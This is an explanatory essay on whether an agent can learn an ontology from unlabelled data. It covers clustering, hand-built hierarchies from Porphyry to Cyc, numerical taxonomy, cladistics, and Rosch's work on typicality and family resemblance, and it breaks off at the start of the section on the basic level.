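# Emergent and imposed ontologies: can an agent learn its categories from unlabelled data?

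## What an ontology is, and what learning one would mean

An ontology is a system of categories and the relations and rules that connect them. For example, "canaries are birds, birds are animals, and animals need food" could be part of an ontology. People write ontologies for hospitals, shops and websites so that programs can sort records and draw conclusions from them. Categories also form without anyone writing them down, both in children and in neural networks that learn from data that no one has labelled. Since the 1950s, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how much a learner can work out this way and whether the result counts as an ontology.

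The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Computer scientists borrowed it for something more modest, which Gruber (2009), in *Ontology (Definition)*, calls an "explicit specification of a conceptualization", repeating his formula from the 1990s. This is a statement of which objects, concepts and relationships someone presumes to exist in some area of interest. For Gruber, an ontology is an artefact that people design for a purpose, which, taken strictly, rules out an ontology that emerges. Steels (1998), in *The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, used the word more loosely, for "a set of distinctions" that a robot might draw for itself, which leaves open whether an ontology can emerge. Gruber's account also allows some room for emergence, because he notes that an agent can communicate in the terms of an ontology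 without storing its own knowledge in those terms. The categories an agent uses in public may therefore differ from those it uses internally.

### The parts of an ontology

A category is a set of things that someone treats alike. A concept is whatever in an agent's mind or machinery lets it apply the category and reason with it. Neither is the same as the word that names it. Noy and McGuinness point out in *Ontology Development 101*, a beginner's guide, that a designer can rename the class Shrimps to Prawns and still have the same class.

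Instances are the individual things that fall under a category, such as the canary in a particular cage. Designers mostly leave them out of an ontology. An ontology of buildings would not normally list actual buildings, according to the artint.info textbook chapter *Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing*, because its designers cannot know in advance which ones will turn up.

The is-a relation links a specific category to a more general one. Noy and McGuinness give the usual criterion, which is that one class falls under another when anything that belongs to the first must also belong to the second. Every canary is a bird, for example, but not every bird is a canary. The relation is also transitive, so if canaries are birds and birds are animals, canaries are animals. The part of an ontology that orders categories in this way is its taxonomy. A taxonomy is usually a tree, but a category can have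 more than one parent, as port does in being both a red wine and a dessert wine. Other relations link categories in different parts of the taxonomy, such as "produces", which links wineries to wines.

The remaining part of an ontology is its rules, or axioms. The most familiar is inheritance, by which whatever is true of a category is true of everything beneath it. The wine guide attaches a tannin level to red wine, so every Bordeaux and Beaujolais has one. Other rules forbid things, such as a building standing in two distant places at once, and a program can use them to detect contradictions. Ontologies vary a good deal in how much of this they contain. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes lightweight ontologies, which have no such axioms or complex relations, from heavyweight ones, which do.

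Sources differ on where the divisions come from. According to artint.info, agents divide the world into individuals in order to understand it, rather than finding it already divided. Noy and McGuinness call an ontology a reflection of the real world and advise against inventing a class where no natural grouping exists. But they also hold that no domain has a single correct hierarchy, because the best one depends on what people want it for. If they are right about that, a learner with data but no purpose lacks something a human designer uses to choose between hierarchies.

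### Imposed, emergent, and the steps between

An imposed ontology is one that designers fix before the agent learns anything. The standard example is Cyc, a huge ontology written by hand. In an emergent ontology, the categories and relations form through learning. Priss's *Multilevel Approaches to Concepts and Formal Ontologies* describes designed concepts as precise and ordered by inclusion, and emergent concepts as fuzzy and linked by similarity or co-occurrence. But Priss treats these differences as tendencies, matters of degree, or even viewpoints, since an analyst can look at the same system in both ways. For example, engineers designed Google's ranking of web pages, but the ranking draws on links that people made without a common plan.

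The degree becomes easier to state if one asks what exactly the designer supplied. The table runs from the most to the least.

| What the designer gives | What is left to the learner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | Placing items in it | "Animal" and "plant" exist already; the learner files the canary |
| The kinds of structure allowed | Finding the structure of that kind that fits best | The answer must be a tree, but any tree will do |
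| The measure of similarity | Forming the groups | "Count the features two items share" |
| The features | Deciding which of them matter, and forming the groups | "Flies" and "has bark" are on the list, without weights |
| Only a learning rule | Finding the features as well | Raw images or text, and a procedure for reducing errors |

A designer who supplies what is in one row has usually supplied what is in the rows below it too. For example, a designer who fixes a measure of similarity has normally fixed the features. Even in the bottom row, the designer supplies something. Every learner has an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data, and the designer's choice of learning rule is one source of it.

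Steels's agents belong near the bottom. Each agent receives numerical readings of the objects around it through several sensory channels, and must tell one object from the others in view. If its current distinctions fail, it splits the range of an unused channel in two; once all channels are in use, it splits one of the existing ranges further. The agent keeps a record of the distinctions that work and favours them in later rounds. Nobody tells the agent what kinds of object there are, and Steels found that two agents given the same objects could develop different trees of distinctions. However, the channels are still features, and Steels decided that the agents would split ranges in two.

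In newer systems, it is easy to overlook categories that come from outside the data. *Hidden relationships in a document-derived property graph* (2026) describes software that turns documents into a graph of typed entities. Its builders supplied no list of types, and they call the resulting ontology "not a design; it is a residue". But the component that reads the text has to produce type names like Organization and Campaign, and it presumably already has that vocabulary. Without a fixed list, an earlier run on the same documents also ended with 903 labels for entities and 1,315 for links, including permanent near-synonyms, such as Product and Software Product, of the kind Noy and McGuinness warn designers against.

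Current work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as typed links between entities, uses different terms for this contrast. Bian (2025), in *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction*, divides methods into schema-based ones, which start from an explicit list of types and relations, and schema-free ones, which start without one, and also describes systems whose schema changes as they read. "Top-down" and "bottom-up" are less reliable terms, because an ontology called bottom-up may have been built entirely by hand. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) uses "bottom-up" to mean working without a predefined ontology. Noy and McGuinness use it to mean only that a person starts with the most specific classes, such as Pauillac and Margaux, and groups them by hand. LibreTexts' *Bottom-up Ontology Development* applies the term to everything from manual work to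 almost full automation.

### Who supplied the categories, how much, and whether they can change

Talk of imposed and emergent ontologies often runs together three matters that vary independently.

Evolution and society can supply an agent's categories, as can a designer or the agent's own data. An animal that avoided snakes without ever having met one would owe that category to evolution, since no one designed it and the animal did not learn it. A child who hears that whales are mammals gets the category from society. In Steels's experiments, the agents favour distinctions for which the group has successful words, so the group influences even the categories that each agent builds for itself. A language model is harder to classify because its training text is unlabelled but contains the categories of the people who wrote it.

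The table above measures how much is supplied, which does not settle whether the categories can change later. Hand-written ontologies change often. For years all zinfandel was red, so a designer could safely put Zinfandel under Red wine. Then winemakers began to produce a rosé called white zinfandel, and the class had to be split. *OntoKG* (2026) starts from a ready-made schema and has a language model propose edits to it, with tools that check every identifier against the stored data. *OGDA* (2026) describes software that explores a collection of data and proposes changes to an ontology as claims, which it keeps or rejects after testing them against the sources. The stated reason for testing is that a pattern in the data does not by itself establish what the pattern means or how far it extends. By contrast, a network that formed all its categories from data cannot revise them if its training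 has ended and its weights stay fixed.

### Four items and seven features

A feature is a property used to describe or compare items. The table below adapts a small example from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), on how networks acquire knowledge about living things.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
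|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Salmon | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Oak | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Rose | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

These data are unlabelled because no column gives an item's category. They still reflect human judgement, because a person chose the seven columns.

If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the canary becomes the list (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A list of numbers like this is called a vector. A neural network's representation of an input, or embedding, is the vector it encodes that input as. Unlike the numbers in the canary's list, those in an embedding usually have no readable meaning. The network of Saxe and colleagues takes in a signal that identifies an item, turns it into a vector in a middle layer, and uses that vector to predict the item's features. After each attempt,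 the learning rule slightly adjusts the connections to shrink the gap between predicted and observed features. The numbers in the middle layer result from these adjustments, and nobody sets them directly.

In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data itself. For example, one could hide the salmon's entry under "has roots" and train a program to predict it from the rest of the table. The hidden entry is the right answer, so no teacher is needed. Language models learn this way by predicting hidden words, and some image networks do so by matching two views of the same picture.

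Clustering sorts items into groups by their similarity. A simple measure of similarity is the number of features marked "yes" for both items. The canary and the salmon share two (grows, moves), and so do the oak and the rose (grows, has roots). Any animal and any plant share only one (grows). A program that keeps joining the most similar items will therefore join the two animals and the two plants, in either order, before combining the two pairs.

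Dimensionality reduction describes items with fewer numbers while keeping most of the differences between them. If we subtract each column's average from its entries, square the results and add them up, the total is 5. The split between animals and plants accounts for 3, and the differences between canary and salmon and between oak and rose account for 1 each. A single number per item, say +1 for the animals and −1 for the plants, therefore keeps three fifths of the variation in the table but none of the difference between a canary and a salmon.

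### What the groups lack, and three tests

Clustering has found a grouping that any biologist would accept, from a table that doesn't mention animals or plants, but the result is not yet an ontology. The groups have no names, although this is perhaps the least important gap, since an agent can treat animals alike without a word for them and needs the word mainly to share the category with others. The result also lacks directed is-a statements. Similarity is symmetrical, so the canary resembles the salmon as much as the salmon resembles the canary, whereas is-a holds in only one direction. The canary and salmon do form a pair inside the larger group of four, but this is a fact about four listed items, not a claim that every animal is a living thing. Finally, no rule allows a program to conclude that something moves because it is an animal. LibreTexts lists the output of clustering, along with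 spreadsheets and thesauri, among the raw materials from which a developer may build an ontology.

A different use of the same table recovers some of what is missing. In the concept lattices that Priss describes, each concept has a set of members and a set of defining features, and one concept falls under another if all its members also belong to the other. Here the things that fly are among the things that move, which are among the things that grow. This gives the same tree as before, but adds directions and rules such as "whatever flies moves". However, the method accepts any rule that fits all four rows, including the rule that whatever does not move has roots, which is false of mushrooms.

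The gaps in clustering suggest three tests for any system that supposedly learns an ontology: whether its groups are sensible, whether the relations between them are correct, and whether it treats new cases correctly. Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others. *When Does Bigger Help?* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza, 2026) tested 13 language models against existing ontologies, with separate tasks for placing terms in categories, judging is-a links and judging other relations. It scored the answers by F1, which is high only when a model's positive answers are mostly right and it misses few. On MatWerk, a materials science ontology, GPT-5.5 scored 76% for placing terms, 37% for is-a links and 15% for other relations. Scores mostly fall in that order, but on a medical ontology GPT-5.6-Luna scored 10% for placing terms and 41% for is-a links. The term-placing tests on these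 two ontologies had only 29 and 19 items, so the exact gaps mean little, but the unevenness is large enough to justify testing groups and relations separately.

A grouping needs to be tested on new cases because it can be right about every item so far and wrong about the next. If we add a penguin to the table, its row is identical to the salmon's, because it grows, moves and swims but does not fly, so clustering will group it with the fish. Adding a column for feathers only produces a tie, since the penguin then shares three features with the fish and three with the birds. The result depends on which features someone thought to list, and mathematical proofs show that this dependence is general.

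Mistakes of this sort can be dangerous. *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* gives the example of the Destroying Angel, a deadly white toadstool. A picker may mistake a young one for the edible mushrooms it grows among. Grouping by general appearance puts the two together, which is reasonable as a description of how they look. But a picker has to find the features that reliably separate the poisonous from the edible, and overall resemblance does not identify them.

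## Concept trees written by hand, from Porphyry to Cyc

Long before anyone clustered data, philosophers tried to work out by argument which features separate one kind of thing from another. In the third century AD, Porphyry's *Introduction (or Isagoge) to the logical Categories of Aristotle* explained five terms that a reader of Aristotle needed. A genus is a general kind, such as animal, and a species is a narrower kind within it, such as man. A difference is an essential feature that sets a species apart from the rest of its genus, as rationality does for man. The last two terms, property and accident, cover features that a definition should leave out. A property belongs to one species without being part of its essence, like the human capacity to laugh, and an accident is a feature such as being white or sitting down.

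Porphyry's example starts from substance, the most general kind. Some substances are bodies, and some bodies are animate. Animate bodies that have senses are animals, and those without senses are plants. Some animals are rational, and the rational animals that are also mortal are humans. Porphyry includes mortality to exclude the gods, whom he also counts as rational animals. Individuals such as Socrates and Plato are at the bottom of the branch, which later readers drew as a tree.

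He expected such a tree to supply definitions and support proofs. The path down to man gives the definition "mortal rational animal". The proofs rely on inheritance. If Socrates is a man, men are animals and animals are substances, then Socrates is a substance. A clustering alone could not support such proofs because it has no directed relations.

The difficulty lies in choosing the differences. Porphyry says that only humans have a natural ability to sail, so this ability would separate them from other animals, but he rejects it because it is an aptitude and not part of what a human being is. He offers a partial test. Essential differences do not come in degrees, whereas one nose can be more crooked than another. But a natural ability to sail seems to pass that test as easily as rationality does. The order of the differences is also a choice. Porphyry divides animals by rationality first,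 which puts humans with the gods. Dividing them by mortality first would put humans with horses, and the definition of man would be the same. Porphyry declined to say whether genera and species exist in nature or only in thought, because he considered the question too deep for an introduction.

John Wilkins, an English clergyman and a founder of the Royal Society, was less cautious. In his *Essay towards a Real Character, and a Philosophical Language* (1668) he sorted all knowledge into 40 genera, 252 differences and 2,034 species, and invented a language in which a thing's name gives its place in the scheme. The eighteenth genus is Beasts. Its first difference, the whole-footed beasts, includes the horse, the ass, the camel and the elephant. The word for a dog is Zitα: Zi for beasts, t for the fifth difference, and α for the first pair of species. A wolf is Zitαs, where the s marks the opposite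 member of the pair.

Wilkins meant this language for science. According to *John Wilkins' Essay (1668)*, a study of the book's reception, the language's elements were to match the categories of reality one for one, or at least reality as Wilkins saw it. If the tree were correct, anyone who learned a word would also learn what kind of thing it stood for. The Royal Society appointed a committee to examine the scheme, but it never reported, even though Wilkins's contemporaries were enthusiastic.

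Wilkins's characters convey rather little about the things they name. In a passage that Samizdat reprints in *Eco:The Limits of Classification, 2*, Umberto Eco tries to use them to find out how a dog differs from a wolf, and discovers only that the two are opposite members of a pair. The words would not help a traveller who met one of the animals in a forest. Mistakes in the classification would also be hard to correct. Renaming Shrimps to Prawns leaves the class unchanged, but in Wilkins's language a thing's name is its position in the tree, so moving a species to another genus would change the word for it in every book.

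### Quillian's network and what inheritance saves

In the 1960s the computer scientist Ross Quillian was trying to write a program that could understand ordinary text. The program needed a store of knowledge it could use to answer questions nobody had anticipated. For this Quillian proposed the semantic network, a set of nodes for concepts with labelled links between them. For example, an "is-a" link runs from canary to bird, and a "can" link runs from bird to fly. *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*, a report from the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, recommends the format both as a practical way to store facts in a computer and as a theory of human long-term memory.

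The network saves space by storing each fact at the most general node for which it holds. "Can fly" is attached to bird, so to determine whether canaries fly, a program follows the is-a links up from canary until it finds the answer. The network stores exceptions with the concepts they apply to, so a search starting at ostrich finds "cannot fly" before it reaches bird.

How much a tree saves depends on the number of kinds and shared features. For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, with their seven features, listing each item's features separately takes 12 entries. A tree lists each feature only once, with "grows" under living thing, "moves" under animal and "has roots" under plant, but it also needs six is-a links, which brings the total to 13. With 100 kinds of animal that share 20 features, separate lists need 100 × 20 = 2,000 entries for those features, while a tree needs 20 features and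 100 links, or 120 entries. In general, for *n* kinds and *k* shared features, separate lists need *nk* entries and a tree needs *n* + *k*.

### Do people store a tree?

Alan Collins, a psychologist, suspected that human memory might work the same way, and in 1969 he and Quillian tested the idea by timing people as they pressed buttons to mark short sentences true or false. If memory is a tree and following a link takes time, "a canary can sing" should be quick to confirm, because singing is stored with canaries. "A canary can fly" requires a step up to bird, and "a canary has skin" another step up to animal.

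The first results fitted the tree theory, with each additional level adding about 75 milliseconds to response times for sentences about both features and categories, according to *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a chapter of a psychology laboratory manual. Collins and Quillian made predictions only for true sentences. People can reject a false sentence such as "a shark plays basketball" by recalling that sharks have no arms, or that basketball courts are not in the ocean, and the theory cannot predict which reason comes to mind first.

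Later experiments contradicted some of these predictions. In 1973 Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found that people confirm "a dog is an animal" faster than "a dog is a mammal", and "a chicken is an animal" faster than "a chicken is a bird". In a zoologist's tree, mammal lies between dog and animal, so people were quicker to confirm the link with the longer path. Other experiments suggested that the original 75 milliseconds might not measure distance in a tree. People hear that canaries sing far more often than they hear that canaries have skin, and when experimenters controlled for such differences in familiarity, the faster responses to properties stored at lower levels could disappear.

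Rips, Shoben and Smith proposed that people work out most is-a relations by comparing features rather than looking the relations up. To confirm that a dog is an animal, for example, someone can check whether the features of animals are all among the features of dogs. The network's defenders replied by making some links easier to follow than others, depending on how often the two words occur together. This also let them account for typicality effects, such as people confirming that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a strawberry is. However, the change made the theory much less testable, because response times no longer followed from the shape of the tree.

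The network and feature accounts are closer than they look. Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978), in *Issues in Semantic Memory*, concede that one can redraw a set of features as a network by linking each feature to a common node. In their view, the theories differ over whether the mind stores the relation "a robin is a bird" or computes it when asked. Even a network has to compute some relations, because hardly anyone has memorised the sentence "Julius Caesar was a living thing".

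This is hard to test with familiar words, because nobody knows which relations a given person has memorised. A whale enthusiast may remember that killer whales breathe air. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, therefore taught people invented material. In their first experiment, the hierarchy was only implicit in a set of coloured shapes, where, for example, everything of one colour also had the same texture. In the second, people learned nested categories of artificial bugs, and in the third, an explicit tree of new categories. The pattern that Collins and Quillian had predicted appeared only in the fourth experiment, where people learned the hierarchy by memorising pairs of meaningless category names and so had no features to compare. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason along it, but find it difficult and avoid it when they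 can.

That is fairly strong evidence against the tree as an account of everyday memory, although people may not remember newly learned kinds of bugs the way they remember categories they have known since childhood, such as dogs. The tree could still describe how the categories are related, since someone can know that every dog is a mammal and every mammal an animal without storing those facts as a tree.

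### Cyc

Douglas Lenat wanted to put such knowledge into a machine, whether or not people store it that way. He began Cyc in July 1984 at MCC, a consortium that American companies had set up in response to Japan's computing programme, and continued it from 1995 at his own company, Cycorp. He aimed to write down common sense, the background knowledge that people rely on but seldom state. For example, few authors write that people believe cats can breathe.

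To find such knowledge, Cycorp's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to fill something in. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers take "its" to mean the horse's. If "head" is changed to "roof", they take it to mean the barn's, so they must know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. Before entering each fact, the staff generalised it as far as they safely could, in this case to "animals have heads".

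Cyc's first format resembled Quillian's network, but labelled links turned out to be too weak. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, yet the Swedes share one king and do not share one mother, and a link from Swede to king or to mother cannot express the difference. By the late 1980s Cyc was using CycL, a language of formal logic that can. Simple statements in it, which Cycorp calls assertions, look like this:

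```
(#$genls #$Canary #$Bird)
(#$isa #$Tweety #$Canary)
```

The first line means that all canaries are birds, and the second that Tweety is a canary. CycL thus separates two links that English runs together. Its `genls` is the is-a relation of a taxonomy, while its `isa` connects an individual to a category. Rules use variables, which begin with a question mark:

```
(#$implies
  (#$and (#$isa ?X ?KIND) (#$genls ?KIND ?WIDER))
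  (#$isa ?X ?WIDER))
```

If `?X` is Tweety, `?KIND` is canary and `?WIDER` is bird, it follows that Tweety is a bird. This is Porphyry's argument about Socrates in a form a machine can apply.

Lenat and Marcus also work through a longer inference, about whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. People love their children, and a daughter is one of her parent's children, so this person loves the girl. Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what, so the person knows that she is walking. A first step is a significant accomplishment. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, and happy people smile. The program reaches this conclusion by assuming that the person is not smiling and combining statements until it finds a contradiction, and these steps serve as its explanation.

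Not all parents love their children, so the argument is strong but not a proof. Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default, and the system often finds arguments on both sides of a question. It generally gives priority to the more specific one. In an example from Cyc's developers, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc would infer that Fred, who lives in Vitoria, probably speaks Basque.

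Inheritance made the project feasible. Cyc would otherwise have needed roughly 100 million rules to state that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, its staff gave it the Linnaean taxonomy and one rule, that two groups should be assumed to have no members in common unless one lies beneath the other. The rule works because biologists had already spent two centuries arranging the groups.

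### From one knowledge base to many contexts

Much of what people know holds only in certain places, times or stories. Cheering is normal at a football match but not in a lecture, the king of Sweden changes, and Jedi exist only in *Star Wars*. To keep all its statements consistent in a single set, Cyc would have to attach the relevant conditions to each one. Instead, it divides its knowledge into contexts, which Cycorp calls microtheories. Statements in a microtheory share its assumptions, for example that the year is 2023, and need not repeat them. Each microtheory has to be free of outright contradictions, but the knowledge base as a whole does not.

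The contexts form a hierarchy of their own, in which Canadian professional hockey inherits from Canadian sports, professional sports and hockey. When someone enters a statement that seems to contradict an older one, a software tool warns them, and they can often resolve the conflict by working out which context each statement belongs to. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. If a fact holds in one context and a rule that applies to it holds in another, Cyc has to determine where the conclusion holds, a problem that doesn't arise in a knowledge base that isn't divided into contexts.

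Speed was a separate problem. A general theorem prover can in principle work on any CycL statement, but over a million queries in a row that reached Cyc's prover ran out of time, and around 2013 Lenat's team quietly turned it off. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, up from 20 in 1989. One of them answers questions about transitive relations, such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way, by storing all the consequences in advance and looking up the answer. This avoids inference by using more storage, the reverse of Quillian's approach.

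### What Cyc cost, and how people judged it

Cyc grew from about 100,000 terms and a million assertions in 1994 to about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million assertions in 2017. By 2002 it had taken $60 million and 600 person-years of work. Lenat and Marcus put the total at 2,000 person-years by 2023, which would be about $200 million at the earlier cost per person-year. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell, partly because the work became less coherent.

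Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that Cyc is often too slow, and that it handled English less well than the chatbots of 2023. But they claim it can show every step of an argument and the origin of every fact. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, for example, the researchers had databases linking patients' mutations to their diseases, but the correlations were extremely noisy. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain a given correlation, such as one leading from a mutation through a series of reactions to early osteoporosis. The chains usually implied something further, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that the researchers could check in the patient records. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models rather than replacing them.

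In 2015 Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc a "catastrophic failure", saying it needed endless amounts of knowledge and could not develop on its own. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is sympathetic to Lenat's aims, but describes the reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests this may be because the system is closed. Cycorp released a free extract, OpenCyc, but it consisted mainly of taxonomy, and the company withdrew it in 2017. The inference engine's code is also private, so most of the evidence on Cyc's speed and breadth comes from Cycorp itself.

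"Catastrophic failure" seems too strong for a system that could do the work at the Cleveland Clinic. But Domingos's point about development is hard to answer, because after four decades Cyc had tools that suggested generalisations and flagged contradictions, yet people still checked each assertion by hand before adding it.

### Smaller ontologies that people use

Hand-written ontologies have done better where they covered less. WordNet, begun at Princeton in the 1980s, groups English words into sets of synonyms and connects the nouns by is-a links. *WORDNET*, the 1988 report by Miller, Fellbaum and colleagues, mentions theories of lexical memory in its subtitle, so the project belongs to the same line of work as Quillian's network. Version 3.0, from 2006, has about 117,000 synonym sets. Princeton has stopped extending it, but volunteers publish updated editions as Open English WordNet. ImageNet,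 a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train and test vision systems, took its categories from WordNet.

The Gene Ontology started in 1998, when the maintainers of databases on fruit flies, mice and yeast wanted a common vocabulary for what genes do. It now has roughly 40,000 terms in three branches, for molecular functions, biological processes and parts of the cell. Biologists use it mostly to interpret long lists of genes. If an experiment shows that 200 genes become more active in a tumour, software can check which of the ontology's terms are attached to those genes more often than expected by chance.

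The Basic Formal Ontology is much smaller, with a few dozen classes, because it covers only the most general distinctions. It first separates things that persist through time, such as a cell, from things that unfold in time, such as cell division. Hundreds of other ontologies, many of them biomedical, place their own categories under these classes so that they fit together. The Basic Formal Ontology became an international standard in 2021. The people who use these ontologies share a task and can ask an expert what a term should cover, whereas Cyc's staff had to decide this for everyday life, where no one has that authority.

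### Where the categories come from

A hand-written ontology can show why a conclusion follows, because its rules are written down. It can also keep two laboratories from using one word for different things. But it doesn't show how anyone came to have the categories. In each of these projects, a person who already had a concept wrote it down, and Cyc's method of reading texts for gaps worked only because the reader could fill them. Porphyry took rationality to be what makes us human, and Wilkins put camels with horses, but neither described a procedure that could have led someone who didn't already agree to the same classification.

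Cyc also lacks a connection to perception. Lenat and Marcus concede that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and CycL has no advantage there. If someone replaced each name throughout Cyc with its own arbitrary number, every inference would still work, including the one about Tweety, but nobody could tell that it was about a bird. The names connect the system to birds only through the people who read them. A program would need some other way of connecting the category to what canaries look like to recognise one in a photograph, and more rules of the same kind would not provide it.

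## Categories from similarity: clustering in biology, psychology and AI, 1957–1991

Porphyry and Wilkins chose which features mattered. In the 1950s several biologists tried to avoid making that choice. Charles Michener, an expert on bees at the University of Kansas, and his colleague Robert Sokal recorded 122 characters, or traits, for each of 97 bee species, and in 1957 they published a classification calculated from this data. Peter Sneath, a microbiologist in London, was doing much the same for bacteria. He thought all characters should count equally. He reasoned that experts consider a character important because many others vary along with it, so including those others in the data already gives it extra weight. Sokal and Sneath met in 1959 and became the main advocates of what they called numerical taxonomy.

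Their procedure was the kind of clustering that pairs the canary with the salmon and the oak with the rose, applied to a table of organisms and characters. One simple formula scores two organisms by the share of columns on which they agree, counting shared absences as well as shared features. The canary and the salmon agree on five columns out of seven, as do the oak and the rose, while any animal and any plant agree on three. To turn the scores into a tree, Sokal and Michener used a method called average linkage:

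1. Put each organism in a group of its own.
2. Join the two most similar groups.
3. Work out how similar the new group is to each of the others, by averaging over all pairs with one member in each group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only one group is left.

The canary and salmon join at a similarity of 5/7, as do the oak and rose, and the two pairs join at 3/7. Cutting the tree at a chosen level of similarity gives a flat list of categories, and a cut at one half gives animals and plants.

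Adding a fifth organism shows how much the grouping depends on the formula. A mushroom grows but has none of the other six features. It agrees with the canary on five columns, as the salmon does, because neither the mushroom nor the canary swims or has roots, bark or petals. It also agrees with the oak on five. Six pairs therefore tie as the most similar, and a program could start by joining the mushroom to the canary. Another common formula ignores shared absences and divides the number of features two organisms share by the number that at least one of them has. The canary and salmon now score 2/4, the mushroom scores 1/3 with every other organism, and an animal and a plant score 1/5. The program pairs the two animals and the two plants, then adds the mushroom to either pair. If the mushroom joins the animals, the last step averages four scores of 1/5 and two of 1/3, which gives 0.24.

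Both formulas are reasonable, and there were soon many more. In *A Review of Classification*, Cormack (1971) told the Royal Statistical Society that people were clustering data "often irrelevantly and unjustifiably", and complained that there were too many definitions of both similarity and cluster. These competing definitions were awkward for a movement that promised objectivity. By 1970 taxonomists were even testing whether technicians with no training in the subject could collect the characters, but collecting data without bias does not settle which formula to apply. Jon Kleinberg later proved that no clustering method can satisfy a certain set of three plausible requirements.

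### Why descent replaced resemblance

Numerical taxonomists also had trouble saying what their trees represented. Average linkage produces a tree from any table of data, including one describing minerals or kitchen knives. There is reason to expect a tree for living things, because species descend from common ancestors and lineages that have split rarely rejoin. The German entomologist Willi Hennig argued that a classification should show this descent and nothing else. His method, cladistics, became widely known after an English version of his book appeared in 1966, and by the 1980s it had displaced numerical taxonomy in most of biology.

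The two approaches classify crocodiles differently. A crocodile looks much more like a lizard than like a bird, so a method that counts all similarities equally will tend to group it with the lizard. But crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards. Scaly skin and a low, four-legged build are poor evidence of close kinship, because the common ancestor of all three had them and the line leading to birds later changed. Hennig counted only similarities that arose within the group in question, which cladists call shared derived features. Biologists usually check whether a feature is derived by looking at relatives outside the group. If those relatives also have the feature, it probably arose before the group did.

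In principle, one derived feature can outweigh a hundred other resemblances. In 1982 an entomologist united a large group of wasps by a single such feature, the unusual form of the salivary gland openings in their larvae. More often the features conflict, and biologists look for the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Such a tree places the penguin, which matched the salmon on all seven features in the table, with the birds, because fewer changes are needed if swimming evolved twice than if feathers, beaks and hollow-shafted quills all did.

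Cladistics therefore combines an imposed element with an emergent one. Evolutionary theory supplies the relation that the tree represents and a rule about which similarities count. Biologists still have to infer particular relationships, such as the closeness of crocodiles to birds, from bones and, nowadays, from DNA. The theory's use of a tree also limits the approach, because bacteria, which Sneath had started with, often pass genes to unrelated bacteria, and a single tree describes their history less well.

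### Rosch and the decline of definitions

Everyday categories have no evolutionary history that could settle whether, for example, a rug is furniture. Before the 1970s, most psychologists assumed that a definition settled such questions, as "mortal rational animal" was supposed to settle who is human. Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, had noticed that people readily rate some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a chair very typical of furniture and a telephone hardly typical. If membership depended only on a definition, each would either meet it or fail it.

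In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) investigated why some members of a category seem more typical than others. They chose six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 members each. Each of 400 students received one name from each category and had 90 seconds per name to list the item's attributes. Two judges then removed attributes that were clearly false and added ones that clearly applied to an item but that no student had listed for it. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even a shared attribute did not always distinguish its category, since people eat many things besides fruit.

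Rosch and Mervis found that the members of everyday categories such as vehicles and vegetables overlapped in the way Wittgenstein called family resemblance, where each member shares something with some of the others but no attribute is common to all. They weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, then added up the weights for each item. The totals correlated closely with earlier ratings of typicality, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles, such as cars and buses, had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included skates and an elevator, had two. People may feel sure that a category has a definition because they picture its typical members, which share many attributes.

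Correlations like these don't show whether the overlap makes an item typical. Rosch and Mervis therefore taught 30 students to tell apart two invented categories of letter strings. One category ran JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB and so on, so the middle strings shared the most letters with the rest. Students made about half as many errors on the middle strings as on the outer ones (2.8 against 5.5), recognised them faster afterwards (560 milliseconds against 692) and judged them more typical. They had seen every string equally often, but had seen the letters of the middle strings more. In another experiment, strings that shared more letters with the other category were harder to learn and judged less typical.

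Epstein (1982) observed in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology* that psychologists had given up the idea that categories are well defined. They may have gone too far. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know the definition and agree that both numbers satisfy it. So a category can have a strict definition even if people find some members more typical than others. Better evidence against definitions is that hundreds of students found almost nothing common to all furniture, but even this shows only that people can use a category without being able to state a definition.

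### The basic level

A canary is also a bird and an animal, and people treat these categories differently. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) asked 200 students to list attributes for names at three levels of generality. They counted an attribute only if at least six of the 20 students who saw a name listed it. Judges then corrected the lists. The table shows how many attributes remained, averaged over several categories at the two lower levels.

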